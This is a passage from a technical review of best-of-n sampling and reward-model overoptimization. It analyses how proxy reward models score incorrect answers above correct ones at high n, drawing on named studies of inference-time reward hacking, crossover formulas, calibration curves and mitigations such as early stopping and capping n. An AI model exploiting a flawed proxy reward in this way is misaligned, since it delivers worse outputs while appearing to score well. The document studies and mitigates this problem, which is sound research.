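Gold models are still useful because they can label far more outputs than would be practical with human raters. Gao and colleagues followed best-of-n to 60,000 outputs per prompt, and Aouad and colleagues scored more than a million outputs. The gold score is the experiment's target by definition, so the results are valid evidence of how a proxy fails to match the source of its labels. Choosing a gold model from a different family may also reduce shared error. Aouad and colleagues used a gold model based on Llama with proxies based on Qwen, whereas all of Gao and colleagues' models had the GPT-3 architecture. But models from different families can still learn the same mistakes from similar data, and comparing their scores cannot reveal errors they share.

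## Scores of correct and incorrect answers

A program can check mathematics problems, programming tasks and formal proofs without a second reward model. It compares the final answer with a known one, runs the code against tests, or verifies the proof. This check therefore catches mistakes that the proxy shares with a gold model, which scoring with the gold model would miss. Quality V is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one.

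An incorrect answer has a quality of 0, so its error is the score itself. A correct answer has a quality of 1, so its error is the score minus 1. Within each group, the scores therefore have the same distribution as the errors, apart from a constant shift. Raw reward scores have arbitrary units, but linear rescaling can set the average incorrect score to 0 and the average correct score to 1 without changing the shape of either distribution.

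Most of the reassuring theorems assume that error is independent of quality. If it were, the scores of correct and incorrect answers would have the same distribution apart from a shift, so comparing the two distributions tests that assumption. The comparison also shows what best-of-n will do. *Majority of the Bests* (2025) notes that best-of-n returns a correct answer when the highest-scoring correct answer beats the highest-scoring incorrect one.

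### The answers and the reward models

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, by Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, makes this comparison using answers from *Large Language Monkeys*, an earlier study of repeated sampling by Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024). The collection holds 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 problem-model pairs, nearly 29 million in total. The problems come from GSM8K, MATH, CodeContests (competitive programming) and MiniF2F (theorems to be proved in a formal language).

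For GSM8K and MATH, only the final answer is checked, so a solution that reaches the right answer by faulty reasoning is marked correct. Reference answers can also be wrong. Brown and colleagues found one GSM8K problem with a wrong reference answer, which their stronger model never matched in 10,000 attempts. On such a problem, a good reward model appears to fail badly, because the answers it rightly scores highest are all marked incorrect.

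Yano and colleagues scored the answers with six reward models that rank near the top of the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. Four belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 series and have 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The other two, RAMO and a model from the Allen Institute for AI, have 8 billion each. To estimate accuracy at a given n, they drew n of the 10,000 answers, kept the highest-scored one, and repeated this 1,000 times.

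### Which distributions fit the scores

Yano and colleagues fitted nine families of distributions separately to the scores of correct and incorrect answers. They report these fits only for MATH problems answered by Pythia 12B, an older language model much weaker than today's. The table shows how often the fits to incorrect answers passed an Anderson–Darling test, for four of the reward models and six of the families. A skew-normal distribution is a normal distribution with one side stretched.

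| Reward model | Normal | Student-t | Skew-normal | Skewed Student-t | Laplace | Gumbel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork Llama 8B | 45% | 48% | 67% | 63% | 3% | 1% |
| Skywork Qwen 1.7B | 23% | 27% | 43% | 35% | 0% | 8% |
| Skywork Qwen 4B | 20% | 21% | 55% | 52% | 1% | 20% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 9% | 9% | 41% | 34% | 2% | 16% |

Replacing the normal distribution with a heavy-tailed Student-t distribution raises the pass rate by at most four percentage points, while allowing skewness raises it by 20 to 35 points. The normal distribution therefore seems to fail mainly because the scores are skewed, rather than because extreme scores are too common.

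This is only weak evidence about the far tail, because each fit used at most about 300 scores, and the top 1% of 300 is three scores. The sample sizes can be estimated from two figures the paper reports for each fit: the average log-likelihood per score and the Akaike information criterion, which is roughly −2 times the total log-likelihood. For incorrect answers scored by Skywork Qwen 8B, these are about −2.9 and 1,700, which implies about 1,700/5.8, or 290, scores. The other reward models give similar figures, and the fits to correct answers used fewer than 200 scores. A tail as heavy as a Student-t with 3 degrees of freedom would usually distort the whole distribution enough to fail a test of normality, but a heavy tail that begins beyond the 99th percentile would go unnoticed.

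Yano and colleagues wanted instead to show that real scores resemble distributions to which extreme value theory applies, and these include both the normal and the Student-t. Fitting a generalized Pareto distribution to the top 5% of all 10,000 scores would measure tail shape better. For a problem with almost no correct answers, this fit would estimate ξ for the incorrect answers to within about ±0.09, compared with ±0.5 from 300 scores.

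### Higher on average, but less variable

The paper also lists the mean, variance and skewness of the scores for three sets of answers and all six reward models. Correct answers had a higher mean than incorrect ones in all 18 combinations. Incorrect answers had a larger variance in 16, and both exceptions involved Skywork Qwen 4B.

This pattern can make best-of-n fail even if both groups of scores are exactly normal. The highest of n draws from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ is roughly μ + σ√(2 log n). Using c for correct answers and w for wrong ones, the two highest scores are about equal when

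μ_c + σ_c√(2 log n) = μ_w + σ_w√(2 log n).

Solving for n gives the crossover

n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)].

At small n, a correct answer usually scores highest because correct answers have a higher mean score. But the highest incorrect score grows faster with n because σ_w is larger, and it eventually overtakes the highest correct score. Gui and colleagues' proposition about error whose spread depends on quality covers the same case.

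For Llama 3 8B's answers to GSM8K, RAMO's scores have mean −2.8 and variance 0.49 when the answer is correct, and mean −4.0 and variance 1.4 when it is incorrect. The means differ by 1.2, and the standard deviations (0.70 and 1.18) differ by 0.48. The crossover is therefore at exp(1.2²/(2 × 0.48²)), or about 22 when calculated with unrounded standard deviations.

Yano and colleagues acknowledge that this is a leading-order estimate. It also doesn't account for how common correct answers are. The table gives best-of-n accuracy for three shares of correct answers, assuming scores are exactly normal with RAMO's means and variances.

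| n | 10% of answers correct | 50% correct | 80% correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 50% | 80% |
| 7 | 24% | 75% | 92% |
| 22 | 24% | 71% | 90% |
| 100 | 16% | 59% | 84% |
| 1,000 | 4% | 31% | 65% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 8% | 33% |

Accuracy peaks before the crossover in every column, but best-of-n remains better than a random choice until n is somewhere between 200 and 300. Best-of-n picks an incorrect answer more than half the time at every n if only 10% of answers are correct, but only when n is well above 1,000 if 80% are. A more careful calculation of the crossover replaces n with np for correct answers and n(1 − p) for incorrect ones, where p is the share correct. Yano and colleagues tried this in their stopping rule, described below, and saw very little change in accuracy.

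The decline begins because a high enough score is evidence that an answer is incorrect. With RAMO's figures, the strongest evidence that an answer is correct is a score near −2.2, which is about 3.7 times as likely among correct answers as among incorrect ones. Above −0.75, a score is more typical of incorrect answers than of correct ones.

### When a light tail is worse than a heavy one

With equal variances, normal error doesn't stop best-of-n accuracy from rising towards 100% as n grows. With unequal variances, it can lower accuracy more than heavy-tailed error does. Suppose half of all answers are correct, the scores in both groups follow Student-t distributions with 3 degrees of freedom, and the incorrect scores are 1.69 times as spread out as the correct ones, as they are for RAMO. At extreme scores, incorrect answers are then 1.69³, or about 4.8, times as common as correct ones, so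 best-of-n accuracy approaches 1/(1 + 4.8), or about 17%. With normal scores and the same spreads, it approaches zero.

Heavy-tailed scores can also be safe. Yano and colleagues show that best-of-n accuracy approaches 100% as n grows if correct answers have the heavier upper tail. A tail index fitted to all the scores together cannot distinguish this case from one where incorrect answers have the heavier tail, because it does not show which answers are in the tail.

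A grader that only accepts or rejects answers has no extreme scores at all, but it is not fully safe either. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) analyses a system that picks at random among the accepted answers. If the grader accepts a share τ of correct answers and f of incorrect ones, accuracy rises with n towards a ceiling of

τp / (τp + f(1 − p)).

If the system accepts 90% of correct answers (τ = 0.9) and 5% of incorrect ones (f = 0.05), the ceiling on accuracy is 89% when 30% of answers are correct, but only 15% when 1% are. Drawing more samples never lowers accuracy, because a badly overrated answer is no more likely to be submitted than any other accepted answer. If the system submits the highest-scoring answer instead, accuracy again depends on how the upper tails of the correct and incorrect answers' scores compare.

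### Where the crossover falls for real scores

The next table shows the crossover formula's results for several rows of the paper's data. The tail ratio compares the right tail of the incorrect scores with the left, so a value below 1 means the longer tail is on the low side.

| Answers | Reward model | Means (correct, incorrect) | Variances (correct, incorrect) | Skewness, incorrect | Tail ratio, incorrect | Crossover n* |
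|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama 3 8B | RAMO | −2.8, −4.0 | 0.49, 1.4 | −0.97 | 0.75 | 22 |
| GSM8K, Llama 3 8B | Skywork Qwen 1.7B | 4.2, 1.1 | 1.9, 5.3 | −0.77 | 0.72 | 280 |
| MATH, Llama 3 8B | RAMO | −2.1, −3.2 | 2.0, 4.3 | −1.3 | 0.65 | 4 |
| MATH, Llama 3 8B | Skywork Llama 8B | 18, 11 | 53, 74 | 0.41 | 1.3 | About 1 million |
| MATH, Llama 3 8B | Skywork Qwen 4B | 17, 11 | 35, 22 | 0.39 | 1.1 | None |
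| MATH, Pythia 12B | Skywork Qwen 8B | −0.78, −5.2 | 19, 20 | 0.30 | 1.3 | Above 10⁸⁰ |

The crossover is very sensitive to small differences in spread. For Skywork Llama 8B on MATH, it could be anywhere from about 12,000 to 600 million because of rounding in the published figures alone. A larger variance among incorrect answers may therefore have no practical effect, as in the last row.

Of the 16 combinations in which incorrect answers' scores vary more, nine have a crossover below 10,000. In all nine, the incorrect scores are skewed towards low values, so some of their extra variance comes from very low scores, which best-of-n never selects. The correct scores are also skewed low, so the variances alone don't show which group has the wider upper tail. If both upper tails are thinner than those of a normal distribution, the real crossover is probably at a larger n than the formula suggests,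 and it may not exist.

### How often the pattern occurs

Yano and colleagues also compared means and standard deviations for each problem. Their figures imply the following split, shown with the behaviour that normally distributed scores would produce as n grows.

| | Incorrect answers vary more | Correct answers vary more |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers have the higher mean | 70.76%: accuracy rises, then falls | 18.13%: accuracy keeps rising |
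| Incorrect answers have the higher mean | 9.72%: accuracy falls | 1.39%: accuracy falls, then recovers |

Scores varied more among incorrect answers than among correct ones in about 80% of cases, so error clearly depends on quality for these reward models, the kind of dependence Kwa and colleagues suspected. The exact share is less certain, because a variance estimated from a few correct answers is usually too low. With three correct answers, the estimate falls below the true variance about 63% of the time if the scores are normally distributed.

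The 70.76% figure counts cases in which normal scores would eventually make best-of-n fail, possibly at an n that nobody would use, not cases in which it did fail. Accuracy averaged over all problems rose between n = 32 and n = 8,192 for all four reward models whose results the paper tabulates. With Skywork Qwen 8B, for example, it rose from 33.5% to 39.5%. The paper reports that declines were particularly common with RAMO.

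*Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (2026) reports less favourable results at a much smaller n. Fourteen graders, one of which just measured length, scored 32 answers per question on five benchmarks with checkable answers. In 30 of the 70 grader-benchmark combinations, choosing the highest-scored answer did worse than always taking the answer in one fixed position, such as the seventh. The comparison is somewhat harsh because it uses whichever position turned out best. With about 500 questions per benchmark, luck alone could put that position four or five percentage points above the average. A useful reward model should still beat it comfortably.

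### Stopping before the crossover

Yano and colleagues turned the crossover formula into a rule for when to stop sampling. The rule needs no correctness labels:

1. After each new answer, fit a mixture of two normal distributions to the scores so far.
2. Treat the component with the higher mean as the correct answers and the other as the incorrect ones.
3. If the lower component has the larger spread, calculate n* from the two components.
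4. Stop if at least 32 answers have been drawn and n* is no greater than the number drawn, then return the highest-scored answer.

The table shows results for a planned budget of 8,192 answers. "Declining problems" are those on which the paper found that ordinary best-of-n lost accuracy.

| Reward model | All problems, full budget | All problems, early stopping | Declining problems, full budget | Declining problems, early stopping | Sampling saved |
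|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork Qwen 1.7B | 37.3% | 37.3% | 3.7% | 7.9% | 27.6% |
| Skywork Qwen 4B | 37.5% | 37.6% | 17.9% | 20.0% | 21.0% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 39.5% | 39.4% | 4.9% | 8.6% | 27.9% |
| Allen Institute 8B | 34.3% | 35.0% | 5.7% | 11.6% | 32.0% |

Early stopping mainly helps because it reduces sampling by 21% to 32%, since overall accuracy barely changes for the three Skywork models. On declining problems, it recovers only part of the loss. With Skywork Qwen 1.7B, accuracy on these problems was about 16% at n = 128, twice the accuracy with early stopping at the full budget.

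The collapse on declining problems may also be less systematic than it looks. When each draw takes 8,192 answers from the same pool of 10,000, the top-scored answer is nearly always one of the same few. Selecting problems where accuracy fell therefore partly means selecting problems where one or two of these answers happened to be wrong.

The rule's weakest step is treating the two components as correct and incorrect answers. Yano and colleagues argue that harmful mistakes are rare, because only 1.39% of cases combine a higher mean for incorrect answers with a larger spread for correct ones. In those cases, the rule could stop before accuracy recovers. They suggest applying the rule only when the means differ by at least 1.0. That would cut the risky cases to 0.40% of all cases, while the rule could still apply in 57.19%, or about four-fifths of the rise-then-fall group. But the relative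 size of a 1.0 gap depends on the reward model. It is most of the distance between RAMO's two means on GSM8K, but less than a fifth of the distance for Skywork Llama 8B.

These percentages also come from the true labels, so they don't show whether the fitted components match the two groups. A mixture fit always returns two components, even if every answer is wrong, and they might separate long answers from short ones or one common mistake from another. A developer with an answer checker could use it to select answers directly, so the rule would be most useful on open-ended tasks with no checker, which Yano and colleagues leave to future work.

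## True quality at the highest score ranks

A tail index describes how often extreme scores occur, but best-of-n users need to know how good the highest-scoring outputs are. Researchers can measure this directly by scoring many outputs for each prompt, sorting them by score and checking the quality of those near the top. This method requires labels for true quality, but no fitted distribution or assumption about whether error depends on quality. Gui and colleagues applied it to simulated errors, mathematics answers and a public collection of scored outputs in *Whether or Where?*.

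### The calibration curve

The calibration curve Q(u) gives the average true quality of outputs at score quantile u for their prompt. The formula for best-of-n quality follows from the distribution of the score quantile of the highest-scoring output.

If there are no ties, the quantiles of n sampled outputs are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Best-of-n keeps the output with the highest quantile. That quantile is below u only if all n are, which happens with probability uⁿ, so its density is the derivative, n·u^(n−1). An output at quantile u has expected quality Q(u), and knowing that the other n − 1 outputs scored lower does not change this. Averaging over the winner's possible quantiles gives its expected quality, B(n):

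B(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · n·u^(n−1) du.

Gui and colleagues took this approach from *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025), which uses it to choose n.

B(n) depends only on the order of the scores. An increasing rescaling, even one that differs from prompt to prompt, keeps every output at the same rank, so Q and B(n) stay the same. Arbitrary zero points and fixed score ranges distort tail indices, but they don't affect B(n) or Q as long as rounding does not create ties.

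With K scored outputs per prompt, the expected quality of best-of-n can be calculated without simulation for any n up to K. The output ranked j-th from the bottom wins with probability C(j − 1, n − 1)/C(K, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The expected quality is the sum of each rank's average quality times this probability. If K = 32, the top four outputs account for 70% of best-of-8 winners, and the top one always wins best-of-32.

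### A drop in the top 1%

Suppose 40% of answers in the lower half of the scores are correct. From the median to the 99th percentile 70% are correct, but in the top 1% only 20% are. The integral then becomes

B(n) = 0.2 + 0.5 · 0.99ⁿ − 0.3 · 0.5ⁿ.

At n = 4, accuracy is 0.2 + 0.480 − 0.019, or 66.2%. At n = 256, 0.99ⁿ is 0.076 and 0.5ⁿ is negligible, so accuracy is 23.8%. The table compares this curve with one that stays at 70% through the highest score ranks.

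| n | Accuracy with the drop | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.5% | 55.0% |
| 4 | 66.2% | 68.1% |
| 16 | 62.6% | 70.0% |
| 64 | 46.3% | 70.0% |
| 256 | 23.8% | 70.0% |

The drop would barely change the reward model's score on a standard benchmark. If every prompt has this curve, the model ranks a correct answer above an incorrect one 64.1% of the time, compared with 65.2% without the drop.

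### What one more output adds

Gui and colleagues also derived the gain from drawing one more output:

B(n + 1) − B(n) = ∫ uⁿ(1 − u) dQ(u),

where dQ(u) is the change in the curve at u. A new output matters only if it beats the current winner, in which case the expected quality changes by the rise or fall in Q between their two quantiles. The factor uⁿ(1 − u) is the probability that the current winner lies below u and the new output above it. It is largest at u = n/(n + 1), so the step from 99 to 100 outputs depends mostly on how Q changes near the 99th percentile.

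The best-of-n curve, B(n), therefore changes direction at most as many times as Q does. If Q rises and then falls, B(n) has a single peak, so a developer can stop at the first n where adding another output would not raise B(n).

Khalaf and colleagues state a stronger result, that B(n) has at most one turning point for any bounded measure of quality. This is true if Q has at most one turning point, but not in general. Suppose 20% of answers are correct in the lower half of the scores, 80% between the 50th and 90th percentiles, 20% between the 90th and 99.9th, and 80% above that. Accuracy then rises to 56% at n = 3, falls to 23% around n = 50 and rises again to 58% by n = 1,000. Someone who stopped testing at n = 50 would wrongly conclude that large n is always harmful.

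### Simulated errors

Gui and colleagues simulated 162 settings by combining three distributions of quality, nine kinds of error and six correlations between score and quality, from 0.5 to 0.95. The errors were normal, Laplace, Student-t with six different degrees of freedom, or proportional in size to quality. For each setting they drew 20,000 sets of 512 outputs. They counted a decline only if the 95% interval for the drop between the peak and n = 512 lay above zero, after adjusting for having picked the peak from the same data.

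| Distribution of quality | Clear decline | Highest at n = 512 | Plateau or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 24 | 20 | 10 |
| Right or wrong, equally likely | 28 | 7 | 19 |
| Normal | 17 | 31 | 6 |

The three-regime theorem requires bounded quality. Uniform quality is bounded, and the results for it match the theorem. The 24 declines are the Student-t cases mentioned earlier, with 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom. Normal errors produced no clear decline under any distribution of quality.

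A higher correlation delayed the decline and made it smaller. With 2.5 degrees of freedom and uniform quality, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the peak from n = 12 to n = 32 and reduced the later drop from 0.50 to 0.30 standard deviations of quality. With 6 degrees of freedom and a correlation of 0.95, the peak came at n = 128 and the drop was only 0.018.

Student-t error with 30 degrees of freedom never produced a clear decline, although in theory it eventually returns quality to the average. The reason is where its tail begins to differ from a normal one. With ν degrees of freedom, the logarithm of the density falls ever more steeply out to √ν scale units from the center, as it does for a normal error, and less steeply beyond. Expected quality starts to fall only at scores around that distance. Gui and colleagues therefore estimate that best-of-n peaks near

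n ≈ 1/P(T > √ν),

where T is a standard Student-t variable. This gives 11 for ν = 3 and 26 for ν = 5, close to the exact values of 11 and 22 to 24 that they calculated for right-or-wrong answers. For ν = 30 the same rule gives about 330,000, so a test that stops at 512 ends long before the peak. The later decline is also very slow, as the rate n^(−1/ν) implies.

Light-tailed error can hide a decline in the same way. In the simulations with normal error whose spread was largest for bad outputs, true quality peaked at n = 4 when the correlation was 0.5 and at n = 32 when it was 0.8. At 0.9 and 0.95, quality had not declined by n = 512, even though it must eventually approach its minimum.

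### Mathematics answers with and without the question

To test real reward models, Gui and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write 256 answers to each of the 500 problems in MATH-500, a subset of MATH, and to each of 1,319 GSM8K problems. Three reward models from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series and a fourth, Tülu 3 8B, scored every answer twice, once with the question and once without it.

When the reward models were given the question, none of the eight combinations of reward model and dataset showed a clear decline by n = 256, although the intervals do not rule out losses of up to 2.8 percentage points. Without the question, there was one clear failure, in which Tülu's accuracy on MATH-500 peaked at n = 4 and then fell by 5.97 percentage points.

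The obvious explanation is that Tülu cannot judge an answer without knowing the question. To test this, Gui and colleagues ran two more versions with Tülu and one Skywork model. The masked version replaced the question with "[Question omitted]", and the shuffled version paired each answer with the wrong question. In the table, rank accuracy is how often a correct answer scores higher than an incorrect answer to the same problem. The next column gives accuracy among the top 1% of scores minus average accuracy, in percentage points.

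| Reward model | Input | Rank accuracy | Top 1% minus average | Best n | Points lost by n = 256 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | Question and answer | 0.741 | +5.4 | 64 | 0.5 (−1.2 to 2.2) |
| Tülu 3 8B | Answer only | 0.581 | −3.1 | 4 | 6.0 (3.2 to 8.8) |
| Tülu 3 8B | Masked question | 0.698 | +4.9 | 96 | 0.8 (−0.7 to 2.3) |
| Tülu 3 8B | Shuffled question | 0.613 | +2.3 | 16 | 1.0 (−1.4 to 3.4) |
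| Skywork Qwen3-4B | Question and answer | 0.812 | +8.4 | 256 | None |
| Skywork Qwen3-4B | Answer only | 0.799 | +10.1 | 256 | None |
| Skywork Qwen3-4B | Masked question | 0.792 | +8.9 | 256 | None |
| Skywork Qwen3-4B | Shuffled question | 0.639 | +0.5 | 8 | 2.3 (−0.3 to 4.8) |

The masked version also withholds the question, yet Tülu did nearly as well with it as with the real question, so the missing question cannot be the whole cause of Tülu's failure on the answer-only version. The answer-only version also presents the answer as the user's message instead of the assistant's reply, and Tülu may have failed because this format was unfamiliar. A preference for long answers does not explain the failure, since Tülu's top-scored answers were shorter than the rest. They were also less likely to contain a clearly marked final answer.

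On GSM8K, Tülu's rank accuracy without the question was even lower, at 0.569, but accuracy fell by only 0.2 points after its peak. The two datasets would have seemed about equally risky from rank accuracy alone. But GSM8K is easier, which may leave less room for accuracy to fall.

### Failures on code

Gui and colleagues then used public data from *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024). The data has 32 answers to each prompt, all from one of four language models (Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Claude 3 Haiku or GPT-4o mini). The prompts come from five benchmarks with automatic checks: MATH, MMLU-Pro (general knowledge), GPQA (graduate-level science), IFEval (following instructions) and MBPP+ (short Python programs). Thirteen trained reward models scored the answers, which gives 65 combinations of reward model and benchmark.

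With 32 answers per prompt, Gui and colleagues defined top-rank quality as the accuracy of the four highest-scored answers minus the average accuracy. This difference was negative in six of the 65 combinations, all on MBPP+.

| Reward model, on MBPP+ | Rank accuracy | Top four minus average (points) | Best n | Points lost by n = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B | 0.452 | −11.4 | 1 | 17.1 |
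| Starling-7B | 0.387 | −15.7 | 1 | 16.5 |
| Nemotron-340B | 0.477 | −6.8 | 1 | 7.6 |
| Eurus-7B | 0.537 | −1.4 | 2 | 5.9 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 0.464 | −3.9 | 1 | 4.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.514 | −2.8 | 2 | 4.3 |

Only Eurus shows the classic pattern, in which true quality rises with score and then falls by a statistically clear amount. Four of the other reward models fail across the whole ranking more than in its far tail. Their rank accuracy is below 0.5, so they score incorrect programs above correct ones more often than not, and any selection by score lowers quality.

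Kwa and colleagues found that the Starling-7B reward model's scores on Llama 7B-chat outputs looked light-tailed. The same reward model lost 16.5 points when selecting programs. The two findings do not conflict, because the Llama outputs were short pieces of general text, but the light score tail did not predict the loss on programs.

The failures also depend on which language model wrote the programs. Eurus's top four programs were 13.0 points better than average when Llama 3 8B wrote them but 12.7 points worse when Claude 3 Haiku did. The top four from each of the other five reward models were also better than average for some language models and worse for others.

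The top-scored incorrect programs looked more polished than other incorrect ones. They were about 13% longer, and they were more likely to run without syntax errors, define the requested function and include documentation, but they were 13 percentage points less likely to contain examples or test assertions. Gui and colleagues do not claim that any of these features caused the high scores.

Frick and colleagues had already noticed that many reward models overoptimize on this benchmark. They generally removed prompts for which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the answers were correct. The data therefore provide little evidence about very hard prompts, where even a few overrated answers can outnumber the correct ones.

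A reward model that fails on code can still be useful for training. Frick and colleagues used nine of the reward models to choose preferred answers for training Llama 3.1 8B, and had users compare the resulting models. The version trained with InternLM2-7B received a rating of 1204, clearly above the original model's 1178. The training prompts were mostly general user requests, which may explain why the reward model's weakness on code did not outweigh the benefit.

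### Which measurements predict a failure

Gui and colleagues next asked which measurements could identify the failures in advance. They split the prompts for each of the 65 combinations into two halves, chose the best n up to 32 on one half, and checked on the other half whether limiting n to that value beat best-of-32. They then swapped the halves and repeated the check, for 130 tests in total. The limit clearly helped in nine tests, eight on MBPP+ and one on GPQA.

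They compared three predictors by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen test in which the limit helped has a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen test in which it did not. AUC is about 0.5 for a useless predictor and 1 for a perfect one.

| Predictor | Labels needed | AUC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low top-rank quality | Yes | 0.983 | 0.954 to 0.998 |
| Low rank accuracy | Yes | 0.972 | 0.927 to 0.995 |
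| Wide spread of scores in the tail | No | 0.355 | 0.133 to 0.589 |

Top-rank quality was bound to do well. The highest-scored of 32 answers is the best-of-32 winner, so the accuracy of the top four almost directly measures the outcome, though on different prompts. Ordinary rank accuracy did almost as well, which is more surprising.

The data cannot show whether top-rank quality or rank accuracy better predicts when the limit helps. Pairing each of the nine tests in which the limit helped with each of the 121 in which it did not gives 1,089 comparisons. Top-rank quality gets about 19 of these wrong and rank accuracy about 30, but the 95% interval for the difference in AUC includes zero, running from −0.003 to 0.042. More tests of the same kind might not settle the question, because all six combinations with poor top-rank quality also have poor rank accuracy, at most 0.537. Researchers would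 need reward models with good rank accuracy but poor top-rank quality to separate the two predictors.

A reward model can have high rank accuracy and still fail at best-of-n selection. Suppose a prompt has 16 correct and 16 incorrect answers, and the reward model ranks one incorrect answer first but every correct answer above the other 15. Its rank accuracy is 240/256, or 94%, yet best-of-32 returns an incorrect answer.

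*Ninety-Six Percent Correct* supports the strong result for rank accuracy. It ranked reward models on the same data by how much accuracy best-of-32 lost relative to the best available answer. Rank accuracy matched this ranking more closely than the ordinary correlation between score and correctness did. The median Kendall's τ across the five benchmarks was 0.86 for rank accuracy and 0.64 for the correlation, where 1 means two rankings agree completely and about 0 means they are unrelated. However, the analysis adds no new cases, so it can't show how rank accuracy would perform if a failure were confined to the highest score ranks.

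The AUC of 0.355 means that combinations with a wider score tail tended to be slightly safer, but the interval includes 0.5, so the spread may carry no information. Neither the spread nor a tail index fitted to all the scores together shows whether the top scores belong to correct or incorrect answers, so studies that use scores without labels have to assume something about how scores relate to quality.

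The result does not rule out every such method. The spread is a crude summary, and 32 answers per prompt are too few to fit a tail index well. Gui and colleagues could not test *Best-of-Tails*, which sets its selection rule from a Hill estimate of the scores, because the public scores have no fixed maximum to measure from. The AUC also applies only to best-of-n, while penalized training depends on the size of the scores as well.

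### Limiting the number of outputs

If Q turns down near the top, a developer can cap n. Gui and colleagues tested a simple rule on the same two halves of the data. If top-rank quality is negative on one half, the rule picks the n that was best on that half. Otherwise it keeps n = 32. They then measured accuracy on the other half.

Across all 65 combinations, the rule raised accuracy by 0.85 percentage points on average (95% interval 0.19 to 1.68). Almost all of the gain came from the six combinations with negative top-rank quality, which gained 9.2 points on average. After correction for multiple tests, the gain was statistically clear for Eurus, Starling, InternLM2-7B and Nemotron, but not for Skywork-Llama or InternLM2-1.8B.

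In four of the six cases the best n was 1, so the cap there means not using the reward model. Replacing the reward model might work better. In Frick and colleagues' test on MBPP+, an 8-billion-parameter reward model called OffsetBias preferred the correct program in 74% of pairs.

Gui and colleagues compared the cap with soft best-of-n, which draws one of the 32 answers at random with weights proportional to exp(λu), where u is the answer's score quantile. They chose λ on the labelled half. Soft best-of-n gained 9.16 points on the six problem cases and the cap gained 9.24, so neither had a meaningful advantage. The cap needs less compute, because soft best-of-n still generates all 32 answers.

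Khalaf and colleagues earlier proposed a similar method, HedgeTune, which uses labelled outputs to find the n at which B(n) stops rising, or the best λ for soft best-of-n. In one test, they took 60,000 responses to a single prompt and made the proxy agree with true quality except among the top 5% of scores, where higher scores meant lower quality. From about n = 50, soft best-of-n with a tuned λ gave roughly 10% higher quality than ordinary best-of-n.

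Both methods need labels. The early-stopping rule in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* avoids labels by inferring the groups of correct and incorrect answers from the scores, but it depends on that inference being right. A cap is specific to the task, reward model and language model on which the developer measured it, as Eurus's opposite results on programs from Llama 3 and Claude 3 show.

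## Human relabelling of top-scored outputs

Many tasks have no answer key. A program can't check whether a summary is faithful or advice is sensible, and a gold model, though far cheaper than people, can share the proxy's mistakes. Researchers can instead ask people to rate the outputs that the reward model scores highest. This estimates the calibration curve, with human ratings standing in for true quality:

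1. Draw many outputs for each prompt from the starting model and score them all.
2. Rank the outputs for each prompt and divide the ranking into score bands.
3. Pick the same number of outputs from every band, along with a random comparison set from the whole range.
4. Shuffle these outputs together and give them to several people, who see neither the scores nor the bands.
5. Plot the average rating in each band against the score.

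The comparison set shows how these raters judge unselected outputs, which is the baseline that best-of-n must exceed. Shuffling matters because raters' standards can drift over a long project.

### Choosing the score bands

The score bands should get narrower towards the top, because most selected outputs come from there. The table shows which bands the best-of-n winners come from.

| Score band | Random sample | Best-of-16 winners | Best-of-64 winners | Best-of-1,000 winners |
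|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below the 90th percentile | 90% | 19% | 0.1% | None |
| 90th to 99th | 9% | 67% | 52% | Under 0.01% |
| 99th to 99.9th | 0.9% | 13% | 41% | 37% |
| Top 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.6% | 6% | 63% |

If people label a random sample, about 90% of the labels go to outputs in the bottom 90% of reward-model scores, which supply about one best-of-64 winner in 850. To get 300 labels in the top 0.1% this way, people would have to rate about 300,000 outputs. In *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), a study of long answers with web references, a careful comparison of two answers took about ten minutes. At that rate, 300,000 judgements would take 50,000 hours. If the reward model scores all 300,000 outputs first and people judge only the top 300, their work takes 50 hours.

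Developers can also use the band ratings to predict the quality of best-of-n outputs. Suppose raters accept 60%, 80%, 75% and 50% of outputs in the four bands, from lowest to highest. Weighting these rates by each band's share in the table gives an expected acceptance rate of 62% for a random output, 75% for best-of-16, 76% for best-of-64 and 59% for best-of-1,000. This calculation assumes that quality is constant within each band, so the top band should be no wider than about 1/n for the largest n a developer plans to use.

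Smaller drops take more labels to detect. About 55 labels per band would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 75% to 50% in a two-sided test at the 5% level. The same chance of detecting a fall from 75% to 70% would take about 1,250 labels per band.

### What 300 clean outputs establish

Suppose raters check 300 outputs from the top 1% of scores and find no serious error. If the true error rate in this band is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting that chance to 5% gives a 95% upper limit on the error rate of p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or about 1%. This assumes that the outputs are independent and that raters notice every serious error.

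The limit applies to the band as a whole. Only about 30 of the 300 outputs would come from the top 0.1% of scores, and 30 clean outputs give an upper limit of 9.5%. About three would come from the top 0.01%, where the upper limit is 63% even if all three are clean, so the sample gives almost no information about best-of-10,000.

The relabelled sample also doesn't show the shape of the tail beyond the band. If one output in a million had an enormous error, and all such outputs scored in the top 1%, they would make up one in 10,000 outputs in the band. A sample of 300 would have only a 3% chance of including any of them.

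### People judging increasingly optimized outputs

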